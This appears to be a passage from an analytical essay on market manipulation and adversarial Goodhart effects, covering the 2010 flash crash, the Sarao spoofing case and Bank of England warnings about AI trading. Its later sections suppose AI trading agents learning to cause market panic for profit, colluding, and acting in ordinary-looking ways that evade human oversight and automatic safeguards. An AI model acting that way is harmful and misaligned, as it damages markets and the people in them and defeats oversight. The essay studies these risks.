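The fall then spread to shares, as other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares to match. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover almost immediately. Some individual shares kept falling. Accenture's share price fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50.

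The official account describes no manipulator, so this is accidental steering by Manheim's definitions. But anyone who knew the program's rule could have exploited it by trading back and forth to speed up the program's sales, then buying at the lower price.

In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his program kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, always far enough from the best price to avoid a trade. The program had run for more than two hours before the crash and put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the price. Sarao allegedly made over $40 million from E-mini trading in five years.

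*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found little or no relationship between large orders far from the best price and later price movements. It concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the mutual fund's sales, on a day when traders were already nervous, were enough to explain it. farmdoc daily reached a similar view because Sarao's strategy usually moved the price by about the smallest amount possible.

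Later in 2016 Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*. He was ordered to pay about $38.6 million in penalties and returned profits. His admission doesn't show that the crash would have been avoided without him. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the spoofing played a role, because some programs may have been tracking orders far from the current price.

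They also argue that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash. If so, a manipulator's plan is a poor guide to the damage that might follow. A spoofer trying to move a price slightly could, in bad market conditions, help to start a much larger movement.

### Trading programs that profit from stress

In a 2025 report, the Bank of England warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The models might also exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. Their managers might not intend this or know about it.

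For example, suppose a program makes $1 million on a normal day and $10 million on a day of panic. If selling some shares at a $2 million loss raises the chance of panic from 1% to 30%, the higher chance adds $2.6 million to the program's average profit, leaving a gain of $0.6 million after the loss. A program rewarded only for profit could learn to make the sale without any concept of a panic.

This was a scenario rather than a finding. The Bank said that autonomous AI trading did not yet seem widespread, and that AI could also make markets more resilient by improving how firms manage risk. The experiments in which learning agents manipulated simulated markets make the scenario more plausible, but none tested whether agents would cause a crash.

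In April 2026 the Bank told Parliament that it was running simulations focused on herding, where many programs do the same thing at once (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). By July it was exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

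Herding can happen without a manipulator, so much of this work concerns accidents rather than exploitation. But a market full of programs that react alike is also easier to predict and manipulate.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Exploitation of one agent by another falls mainly under conflict. The report also lists seven factors that can contribute to these failures, including network effects, where a small change in a few agents greatly alters the group's behaviour, and security weaknesses that arise only when agents interact. It doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

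### The case against catastrophe

Past cases give good reason to doubt that adversarial Goodhart will cause a catastrophe. Known losses have been limited. JP Morgan's first scheme was small compared with the Californian market, and the shares that crashed in 2010 recovered the same afternoon. Price caps, the size of the market and the manipulator's own funds limit how much one scheme can take. Even the California blackouts, the most serious harm in any of these cases, had causes besides Enron's trading.

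More capable agents would weaken this point mainly by running more schemes. Software could test many more strategies than JP Morgan's traders did, in parallel and across several markets. Price caps would still limit the financial loss from each scheme, but not the physical damage from a blackout.

People and safety systems can also intervene, as the grid operator did in JP Morgan's Michigan scheme and the automatic trading pause did in 2010. Manheim thinks many systems already act too fast for human oversight to be feasible. The 2010 pause suggests that speed alone doesn't prevent intervention, because exchanges can automate their safeguards too. An agent whose every action looks ordinary would be harder to stop, because nothing it did would alert a person or trigger an automatic safeguard.

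Regulators also repair the rules. California closed several of JP Morgan's loopholes, and *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) describes how the SEC worked with exchanges after the flash crash to introduce trading pauses for individual shares. But repairs can be slow. JP Morgan adapted its bids faster than the grid operators changed their rules. A faster manipulator would widen that gap, unless operators used similar agents to search for loopholes before publishing a rule.

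Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that a manipulator usually needs the system it exploits to keep working. A power company can't profit from high prices if the market collapses. *Attacks on Electricity Markets*, by Barreto and Koutsoukos, models an attacker that tries to profit without damaging the system.

However, this restraint does not apply to a hostile state or to a trader who has bet on a collapse. In Shekari and Beyah's estimates, the state does almost 15 times as much damage as the power company gains in profit. Restraint can also fail when several manipulators share a victim. Suppose ten companies each expect to make $10 million from a market over its remaining life. One of them finds a scheme that would earn it $3 million immediately but has a 20% chance of destroying the market. The company's own expected loss is only $2 million, so it goes ahead, although the combined expected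 loss for all ten companies is $20 million.
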